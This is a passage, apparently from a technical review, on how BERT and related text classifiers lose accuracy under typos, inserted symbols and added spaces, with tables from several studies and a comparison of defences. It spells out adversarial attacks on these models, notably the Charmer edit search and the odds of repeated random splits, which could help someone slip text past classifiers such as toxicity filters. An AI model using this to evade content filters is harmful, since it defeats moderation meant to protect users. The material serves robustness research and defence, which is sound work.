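At the low setting, typing errors on neighbouring keys reduced accuracy on the sentence-pair task to 76.9%, almost the same as with inserted symbols. Joining neighbouring words reduced it only to 86.1%. Eger and Benz suggest that byte-pair encoding lets RoBERTa partly separate joined words again. The amounts of disruption aren't equivalent, though, so this doesn't establish that missing spaces are less harmful than added ones.

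RoBERTa became much more robust when Eger and Benz trained it on altered texts. On the sentence-pair task at the low setting, it scored 85.8% after training on inserted symbols and 84.3% after training on all the other attacks in the benchmark instead, so most of the gain came from exposure to damaged text in general. At the high setting, training on inserted symbols mattered much more. RoBERTa scored 80.8% with that training and 61.1% after training on the other attacks.

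Dhole and colleagues included BERT in their tests of NL-Augmenter. For each task, they used a popular Hugging Face model that was already fine-tuned for it. BERT's task was to classify pairs of questions as duplicates or not, and they altered only the first question in each pair. The two character-level transformations tested on this task lowered BERT's score by 12.5% on average, compared with 5% for 30 transformations that changed whole words.

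Those averages group transformations by type, so they don't show the effect of spaces alone. Even a separate score for the collection's Whitespace Perturbation would mix added spaces with missing ones. Charmer, which often causes BERT to make errors with one or two edits, can add spaces but mostly inserts punctuation. None of these experiments measures the effect of random word splits alone on BERT.

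### Letter typos on BERT

Sun and colleagues tested the smaller lower-case BERT on short film reviews, which it had to classify as favourable or unfavourable. They placed the typos in the same three ways as in their test with people. The table gives BERT's accuracy:

| Number of typos | Most influential words | Least influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
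| 1 | 69.0% | 91.7% | 86.1% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 90.4% | 80.6% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 89.0% | 74.8% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 87.2% | 60.8% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 83.9% | 39.3% |

One typo in the most influential word lowered BERT's accuracy by 23.9 percentage points, about three and a half times as much as one in a random word. Another table in the paper lists the accuracy on the same test as 70.3% instead of 69.0%, which makes little difference. Beyond seven typos, targeting the most influential words stopped lowering accuracy because those words already contained typos.

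In the random-word results, only the word is chosen at random. The paper's algorithm tries several typos in that word, stops if one changes the model's answer, and otherwise keeps the most damaging one. This explains how ten typos could reduce accuracy to 39.3%, even though noise that destroyed all the useful information should leave it near 50% when there are two possible answers. A single typo drawn entirely at random would probably leave accuracy somewhat above 86.1%.

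Sun and colleagues found that insertions were the least harmful type of typo and that keyboard slips, such as "9wn" for "own", were the most harmful. Their insertions could be letters or spaces, but the paper does not report spaces separately, so this result does not show that word splits are mild. Their explanation is that an insertion often leaves most of a word's pieces unchanged, as in "applee". This applies much better to an extra letter at the end of a word than to a space in the middle.

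BERT was far more fragile when it answered questions by picking a phrase from a passage. With intact questions, 80.4% of its answers matched the correct phrase exactly. One typo in a random word of the question reduced this to 35.6%, and one in the most influential word to 23.6%. A question is short, and a misspelled name may remove its only clear link to the passage. A split name could plausibly do the same, so a result from sentiment classification is not enough to judge how splits affect BERT's other uses.

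Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, covered five tasks with the larger BERT. They also tested ELMo, an older model that builds its word vectors from characters. The table shows the scores on clean text, after inserting letters at random places inside words, and, for BERT, after deleting words:

| Task | BERT, clean | BERT, letters inserted | BERT, words deleted | ELMo, clean | ELMo, letters inserted |
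|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 90.4 | 77.4 | 75.1 | 84.8 | 80.4 |
| Sentiment | 92.2 | 77.1 | 73.7 | 87.6 | 79.7 |
| Finding names | 92.6 | 83.6 | 81.4 | 90.2 | 83.0 |
| Sentence similarity | 82.5 | 72.9 | 72.6 | 80.7 | 71.1 |
| Answering questions | 91.6 | 82.7 | 78.4 | 85.5 | 80.6 |

Inserting letters into words lowered BERT's accuracy by 9 to 15 points, which is between two-thirds and nearly all of the drop from deleting words. A misspelled word therefore seems to be of only limited use to BERT. The comparison is rough because the two programs chose their words separately and the results for deleted words come from only 200 texts. Judging how much use BERT gets from a split word would require the same comparison with deleted words.

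ELMo lost less than BERT on four of the five tasks and the same amount on sentence similarity. On question classification and sentiment, it overtook BERT once the text contained inserted letters. This agrees with Gröndahl and colleagues' finding that character-level models handle damaged words better, although ELMo also differs from BERT in design and training.

Moradi and Samwald's losses on sentiment are about twice those that Sun and colleagues found with one typo in a random word. In Sun and colleagues' test, BERT's accuracy fell to a similar level only with two or three typos. The two studies used different versions of BERT, and perhaps different numbers of errors per text. Moradi and Samwald describe their reviews as having five possible labels, but a clean accuracy of 92.2% would be surprisingly high for five labels and looks more like the result of a two-label test, so the exact figures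 deserve some caution.

RoBERTa and XLNet, two successors to BERT, scored higher on clean text but were hardly more robust. Inserting letters lowered the accuracy of each on sentiment by just under 15 points, compared with just over 15 for BERT. Better scores on clean text are therefore poor evidence that a newer encoder can handle damaged words. All these tests date from 2021 or earlier. Their age matters little for the original BERT, whose published weights have not changed, but it makes them weaker evidence about models released since.

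### One try or a hundred

A low average loss doesn't rule out a successful attack, because an attacker may be able to try again, as in the earlier example with 40 possible splits. Suppose that 2% of the possible splits of a sentence change the model's answer. One random split then succeeds 2% of the time. If the attacker makes k independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ᵏ

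If each try independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success passes 50% after 35 tries and reaches about 87% after 100. Li and colleagues' random changes succeeded about 2% of the time on short film reviews, which suggests that a rate this low is realistic, though their test was not limited to added spaces.

The calculation depends on every sentence having the same 2% rate. An experiment that tries one random split per sentence can't establish this, because very different sets of sentences produce the same average:

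| Splits that change the answer | Success with one try | Success with 100 tries | Sentences with any successful split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in every sentence | 2% | 87% | 100% |
| 10% in a fifth of the sentences, none in the rest | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| All in 2% of the sentences, none in the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the last case, extra tries don't help. The vulnerable sentences are probably those where the model was already close to changing its answer, and a long review with many clear words of praise might keep its label after any single split. TextBugger's high success rates suggest that most texts have some weakness, but it could also use look-alike characters and similar words, and could change several words at once. Its rates therefore don't show in how many texts an added space alone would change the model's answer.

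A test on BERT could show how much an attacker gains by trying again, without much computation. Sun and colleagues' set of film reviews has 872 sentences, so trying 100 random splits on each would take 87,200 predictions. The test would have to record the success rate for each sentence, not only the overall average.

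## Defences and what they cost

A defender can repair the text before BERT's tokeniser splits it, train the model on words split into unusual pieces, or change the model in other ways. Spelling correction is one way to repair the text, but many correctors can miss an added space, as in "cha rming", even though it looks like an ordinary typing error. They split the text at spaces first, as BERT does, and then look for a mistake inside each word.

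### Correcting one word at a time

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton published a corrector in 2019 as a defence against letter typos. It is a separate model that rewrites the text before the classifier receives it, so the same corrector can protect classifiers for many tasks. They trained it on words with letters added, dropped, swapped or replaced by neighbours on the keyboard.

A spelling corrector that returns one word for each word it receives can't rejoin "cha" and "rming" into "charming". If it looks for the nearest word to each half, it would tend to return something like "chat arming", because "chat" is one letter away from "cha", and "arming" is one letter away from "rming" while "charming" is three away. Even if the context led it to "charming" for one half, it would still have to return some word for the other.

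*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that replaces each word with a code, and fine-tunes BERT on the codes. Words that are easy to confuse share a code. For example, a single typo can turn both "at" and "aunt" into "aut". If the two words have the same code, the classifier receives the same input whichever one the writer meant, so the program doesn't have to guess.

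The difficulty is deciding which words should share a code. If all words did, typos would have no effect, but the classifier would learn nothing. If every word had its own, the classifier would keep all the information but typos could change the codes. The program groups words according to a weighted sum:

Φ = γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

Stability is high when a word and its typos get the same code, and fidelity is high when common words get different codes. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, words connected by a chain of shared typos go in the same group, so "at" and "about" share a code although no single typo links them. A misspelling gets the code of the most common word it could have come from, and a string that resembles no known word gets a code for unknown words.

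Each word has only a few possible codes, so a program can check every combination and calculate the classifier's exact accuracy against the worst typos an attacker could choose. With one typo allowed in every word, Jones and colleagues report an average accuracy of 71.3% across six tasks. BERT with the older corrector reached only 35.3% against a simple search for harmful typos, and BERT trained on examples with typos 12.2%.

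This guarantee does not cover word splits. It assumes that the attacker replaces each word with one altered word, so the number of words stays the same. A split adds a word, and the program encodes the two halves separately.

### How both defences fared against Charmer

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested both defences with Charmer, their search over single-character edits. For a sentence of l characters, Charmer considers 2l + 1 positions, which are the characters themselves and the gaps around them. It proceeds as follows:

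1. Put a space at each position in turn, or delete the space if there is one already, and record how much this harms the prediction.
2. Keep the 20 most harmful positions. At each of them, try every character that occurs in the dataset, as well as a deletion.
3. Make the most harmful of these edits. If the label has not changed, start again from the altered sentence.

The film-review sentences in SST-2, a standard sentiment test, have 214 positions on average and use 55 different characters. Each edit therefore takes about 214 + 20 × 56 = 1,334 predictions. Step 1 includes every way of splitting one word with one space, but the paper gives no success rate for this step alone.

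Charmer succeeded on 100% of the SST-2 sentences against an undefended BERT, with an average edit distance of 1.47. It mostly inserted punctuation marks, which can have almost the same effect as a word split because BERT's pre-tokenisation also cuts at punctuation. In an example from another dataset, Charmer changes "force" to "for$ce". BERT should cut this into the same pieces as "for ce", with a dollar sign between them. A defence that removed only false spaces would not stop these insertions.

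Earlier tests of the two defences assumed an attacker who follows five rules. Abad Rocamora and colleagues dropped the rules one at a time while keeping the other four. The table shows Charmer's success rate:

| Rule dropped | Typo corrector | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Don't change the same word twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Don't change words of fewer than four characters | 74.61% | 0.96% |
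| Don't change the last character of a word | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Don't change the first character of a word | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Use only lowercase English letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

The rise from 0.96% to 98.09% is the result most relevant to word splits, since an attacker limited to letters can't add a space. But lifting that limit also allows punctuation and every other character in the dataset, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of splits. Rerunning it with only the lowercase letters and the space would come much closer to doing so.

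Both defences also reduced BERT's accuracy on ordinary text, from 92.43% to 88.53% with the corrector and to 83.94% with robust encodings. The corrector did not make the unrestricted attack harder. Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits per sentence with the corrector and 1.47 without it, although the two averages cover slightly different sets of sentences.

The paper's examples show how correction goes wrong. The corrector turned "ch rming", which is split and missing its "a", into "cold running". It also changed "des perate" to "does pleasure", and robust encodings changed "aff ecting" to "adolf eating". These last two words were only split, but each of their sentences contains two other edits, so the splits alone may not have changed the label.

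The output of robust encodings looks strange because each word in it stands for a group of words. In one example, the intact word "acting" comes out as "among", but BERT learned in training what "among" stands for. It had no such training for the codes of "aff" and "ecting" side by side.

A limit on queries would hinder Charmer with fewer drawbacks than either defence, since the attack needs over a thousand predictions per edit. An attacker could get around the limit by preparing the text on another model, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that this succeeded considerably less often. A limit would not stop someone who submits a single randomly split text.

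### Using context to restore words

Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, use BERT itself to restore damaged text, without training it on examples of the damage. Their program has three steps:

1. Cut the text at spaces and compare each word with the entries in BERT's vocabulary by edit distance. Closer entries get higher probabilities.
2. Hide one piece at a time, let BERT estimate which pieces fit the context, and multiply the two sets of probabilities. Repeat this until the number of rounds is twice the number of pieces.
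3. If a word could consist of different pieces, use GPT, a text-generating model, to help choose the most plausible sentence.

Keller and colleagues tested the program on Eger and Benz's benchmark of ten kinds of damage. The task was to recover the original sentence, which is harder than labelling it correctly. They report that the program did about as well as crowd-workers who had seen three examples, and sometimes better. The 2019 corrector did poorly on the same benchmark.

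This comparison with people is weak evidence about word splits because the benchmark's spacing attack removes spaces, as in "Aman isdriving a car". The program can repair that by dividing a word into several pieces, but it has no step that joins two words.

The program's handling of inserted symbols has the same gap. One version adds less distance for deleting a symbol that occurs several times in a word, because an attacker may repeat the same one. It can therefore recover "driving" from "d#ri#ving" at a smaller distance. If the attacker inserts spaces instead, the program splits "d ri ving" into three words before it computes any distance.

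The method also requires a lot of computation. A sentence of 20 pieces takes 40 passes through BERT for each way of dividing it, whereas an ordinary classifier needs one.

### Restoring the spaces

A whitespace corrector adds and removes spaces but changes no other characters. Bast, Hertel and Mohamed (2020), in *Tokenization Repair in the Presence of Spelling Errors*, built one for scanned documents, text extracted from PDF files, and text typed by people. Ideally, it would turn "cha rming" into "charming" and "ch rming" into "chrming", which a spelling corrector could then repair.

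The program goes through the text from left to right and decides, before each letter, whether there should be a space. It combines two character-level networks. One reads the text as repaired so far and predicts what comes next. The other reads the whole text in both directions with all the spaces removed, so misplaced spaces can't mislead it. Each choice adds to a running score S, and lower scores are better:

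no space: S − log(n × (1 − b)) + D

space: S − log(s × b) + I

The left-to-right network gives n, the probability that the letter comes next directly, and s, the probability that a space and then the letter come next. The other network gives b, the probability of a space at this point. D is a penalty for deleting a space from the input, and I is a penalty for inserting one. Each penalty applies only if the choice changes the input.

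The penalties make the program less likely to change the text. For a single position considered alone, it deletes a space only if the version without the space is more than e^D times as probable, which would be about 20 times if D were 3, for example. The program also keeps the five best partial solutions at every step, so it can use later letters to reverse an earlier choice.

Bast and colleagues trained one version on clean text and another on text with misspellings. They compared both with the corrections that Google Docs suggests. The table gives the percentage of text sequences, mostly single sentences or paragraphs, with entirely correct spacing:

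| Text | Left as it was | Google Docs | Trained on clean text | Trained on misspelled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, many spacing errors | 35.0 | 58.4 | 97.3 | 96.8 |
| Wikipedia, few spacing errors, many misspellings | 86.9 | 90.6 | 96.2 | 98.3 |
| Wikipedia, no spaces, many misspellings | 4.1 | 9.1 | 80.2 | 89.0 |
| Text extracted from PDF files | 87.3 | 86.0 | 94.8 | 94.2 |
| Scanned research papers | 62.0 | 67.8 | 76.0 | 79.8 |

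The Wikipedia text with many spacing errors is the closest match to random word splits. It has about one spacing error for every ten words, and roughly half of the errors are added spaces. Bast and colleagues did not run a classifier on the repaired text, but BERT gives its original answer whenever the program restores a sentence exactly. With the version trained on clean text, spacing errors could therefore change BERT's answer on at most 2.7% of these sentences.

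That limit doesn't apply to every kind of split text. Gröndahl and colleagues split every content word, which produces several times as many errors, and Bast and colleagues adjusted the penalties to the type of text. A version with the same penalties for all texts did almost as well, scoring 97.2% on the Wikipedia sentences with many spacing errors. None of these tests involved an attacker who chooses splits that the program fails to repair. For instance, splitting "notable" can produce "The cast is not able", which a cautious program should leave alone.

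The repair program becomes immune to added spaces if it ignores the spaces in its input and sets both penalties to zero. All the ways of splitting a text then produce the same repaired text, so an attacker gains nothing by trying more of them. However, the program also discards correct spaces and sometimes puts them back in the wrong place. On misspelled Wikipedia text, it got 89.0% of the sentences entirely correct, compared with 98.3% when it could use mostly correct spaces. On another benchmark without misspellings, it restored 94.2% of the sequences from text with no spaces.

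Misspellings cause some of the remaining errors. The version trained on clean text tended to split misspelled words, such as "unwnted" into "unw nted", so a defence against word splits can create new ones. That version also tended to join fragments that happened to form a word. For example, it changed "s well", a misspelling of "as well", to "swell". Training on misspelled text reduced these errors. On Wikipedia, the program still made errors on names, foreign words and compounds such as "offseason".

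Spelling correction works better after spacing errors are fixed. On the misspelled Wikipedia text without spaces, Google Docs corrected 4.0% of the errors that involved a wrong letter before whitespace correction and 81.2% after it. The gain was much smaller on text with few spacing errors, from 75.0% to 75.2%.

The main practical drawback is speed. The more accurate method took 2.6 seconds per kilobyte on a Titan X graphics processor. At that rate, a 55-word comment of about 330 characters would take about 0.9 seconds, and a million such comments would take about ten days on one processor. Bast and colleagues, citing Walter (2021), expected that a carefully trained Transformer could match this accuracy and run much faster.

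### Training on words in unusual pieces

A defender can also leave the text unchanged and train the model on words split in different ways. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on text-generating models, using non-canonical tokenisation. During training, a model might sometimes receive "revolution" as [re, v, ol, ution] instead of as one piece.

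Their main task is a set of multiple-choice questions about spelling, such as which of four words ends in "o". They fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters and tested it on questions split into random pieces. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy fell from 94.0% with the usual pieces to 64.2% with random ones. After fine-tuning on moderately varied pieces, it fell only from 94.8% to 94.3%.

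The benefit was even larger when a search program chose the pieces to mislead the model. Accuracy fell to 6.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 69.6% with the best of the training methods that Steger and colleagues highlight. This method is equally likely to pick any of the ways to cut the text with a given number of extra pieces. An older method, which repeatedly divides one piece into two, can't produce some of these cuts. For example, it can't produce [re, vol, ution] if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary.

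Spelling questions are a demanding test of how well a model handles unusual word pieces. Steger and colleagues also tested a larger Llama model, which had not trained on varied pieces, on six general question sets. Cutting words at random lowered its accuracy by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so training on varied pieces may have less room to help on ordinary tasks.

In a simplified one-layer model, changing up to k pieces provably moves the output by at most a constant times √k. The constant depends on the model's weights, and the proof doesn't show that training on varied pieces makes it smaller. But a separate measurement found that such training brought the vectors for different splits of the same word closer together, which a defence against fragmented words needs to do.

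None of these tests adds a space. In BERT, the equivalent training would show the model [char, ##ming] as well as [charming], but never [char, ming], because every piece after the first in an intact word carries the ## mark. This training might still help somewhat with added spaces. With the invented vocabulary used earlier, "cha rming" becomes [cha, r, ##ming]. If the vocabulary also listed "##r", the training could include [cha, ##r, ##ming], which differs from that split in only one piece. The model would still have to learn some other way that the unmarked "r" continues the word.

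Training on real random splits supplies exactly these pieces, and Gröndahl and colleagues found that it restored most of the lost performance in older word-level classifiers. It is the more direct method for a defender concerned only with added spaces, while varied pieces may suit one who also expects other kinds of damage. Both methods add work only during training, and the finished model runs no more slowly on the same input. An experimenter could compare them by fine-tuning BERT once on intact text, once on varied pieces and once on real splits, then testing all three models on new split sentences.

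### Training on attacks

Adversarial training uses harmful examples instead of random ones. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer to find the most harmful single edit for each training sentence. They trained BERT to label the original correctly and to give a similar answer to the altered version. For comparison, they did the same with TextGrad, an attack that replaces whole words. The table shows the results on SST-2, with averages over five training runs for the two defences:

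| Training | Accuracy on clean text | Success of a single-character edit | Success of word replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| With Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| With TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training with Charmer cut the success rate of single-character edits by about two-thirds but gave no protection against word replacements. Training with TextGrad reduced the success rate of word replacements but not of single-character edits. A defence against one kind of change may therefore not work against another. The paper does not report results for added spaces separately, so the protection from Charmer training may not extend to word splits.

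The accuracy figures make it possible to estimate when the defence is worth its cost. Under attack, the standard model still labels 92.43% × (1 − 0.6402) = 33.3% of all sentences correctly. The model trained with Charmer labels 69.5% correctly. If a share q of incoming texts contains such an attack, overall accuracy is

standard: 92.43 − 59.2q

trained with Charmer: 87.20 − 17.7q

The two error rates are equal at q = 0.13, so the defended model makes more errors overall if attackers alter fewer than about one text in eight. It might still suit a toxicity filter, where letting deliberate abuse through could matter more than mislabelling a harmless comment.

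The method may reduce accuracy on clean text by less than the measured 5.2 points, because part of the gap could come from other differences in training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the defended models themselves, with one pass through the data. The standard model's accuracy matches that of the ready-made model they downloaded for their other tests, so it may be that same model.

Searching for harmful edits also slows training. With the standard settings, Charmer needs over a thousand predictions to find one edit in a sentence as long as those in the test set. Adding a randomly split copy of each text, as Gröndahl and colleagues did, needs no search and only doubles the training data.

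A larger model is not an adequate defence by itself. A faster version of Charmer succeeded on 95.47% of the SST-2 sentences that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had classified correctly, although it needed an average of 2.55 edits, compared with 1.74 against BERT.

### Reading characters instead of pieces

A character-level model avoids the problem because an added space is just one more symbol in its input. Random splits did not hurt the performance of Gröndahl and colleagues' character-level classifiers. In Tao and colleagues' tests, the character-level encoder CANINE handled replaced letters better than models that read word pieces. These results give good reason to expect CANINE to handle word splits well, but there is no direct measurement of this.

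Character-level models have to process much longer inputs. Twenty five-letter words separated by single spaces have 119 characters. If BERT uses 13 pieces for every 12 words, as in Kumar and colleagues' sample sentence, it needs about 22 pieces for the same text. A character-level model of the same design would process 5.4 times as many vectors. Attention computes a score for each pair of positions, so the number of scores would rise from 22² = 484 to 119² = 14,161, about 29 times as many.

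Splitting words into characters also reduces how much text fits in the input. BERT accepts up to 512 positions, enough for about 470 such words as pieces but only about 85 as characters. Designers can reduce these problems by combining neighbouring characters before the main layers, as CANINE does.

Byte-level models such as ByT5 also have to process long inputs. An ordinary English letter takes up one byte, so English text is as long as it is for a character-level model, and a Cyrillic letter takes up two. But a byte-level model needs no unknown token, because any text can be written with the 256 possible bytes.

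A defender who switches to either kind of model also can't reuse BERT's weights, because BERT's vectors represent word pieces. They have to fine-tune another pre-trained model for every task. Accuracy on clean text may fall too. The character-based ELMo scored lower than BERT on all five of Moradi and Samwald's tasks, although ELMo is also an older design.

A whitespace corrector is a compromise that reads characters without replacing BERT. Bast and colleagues use two networks with about 18 million parameters in total, a sixth as many as the smaller BERT. Their program is slow despite being small, because it has to choose the spaces one at a time.
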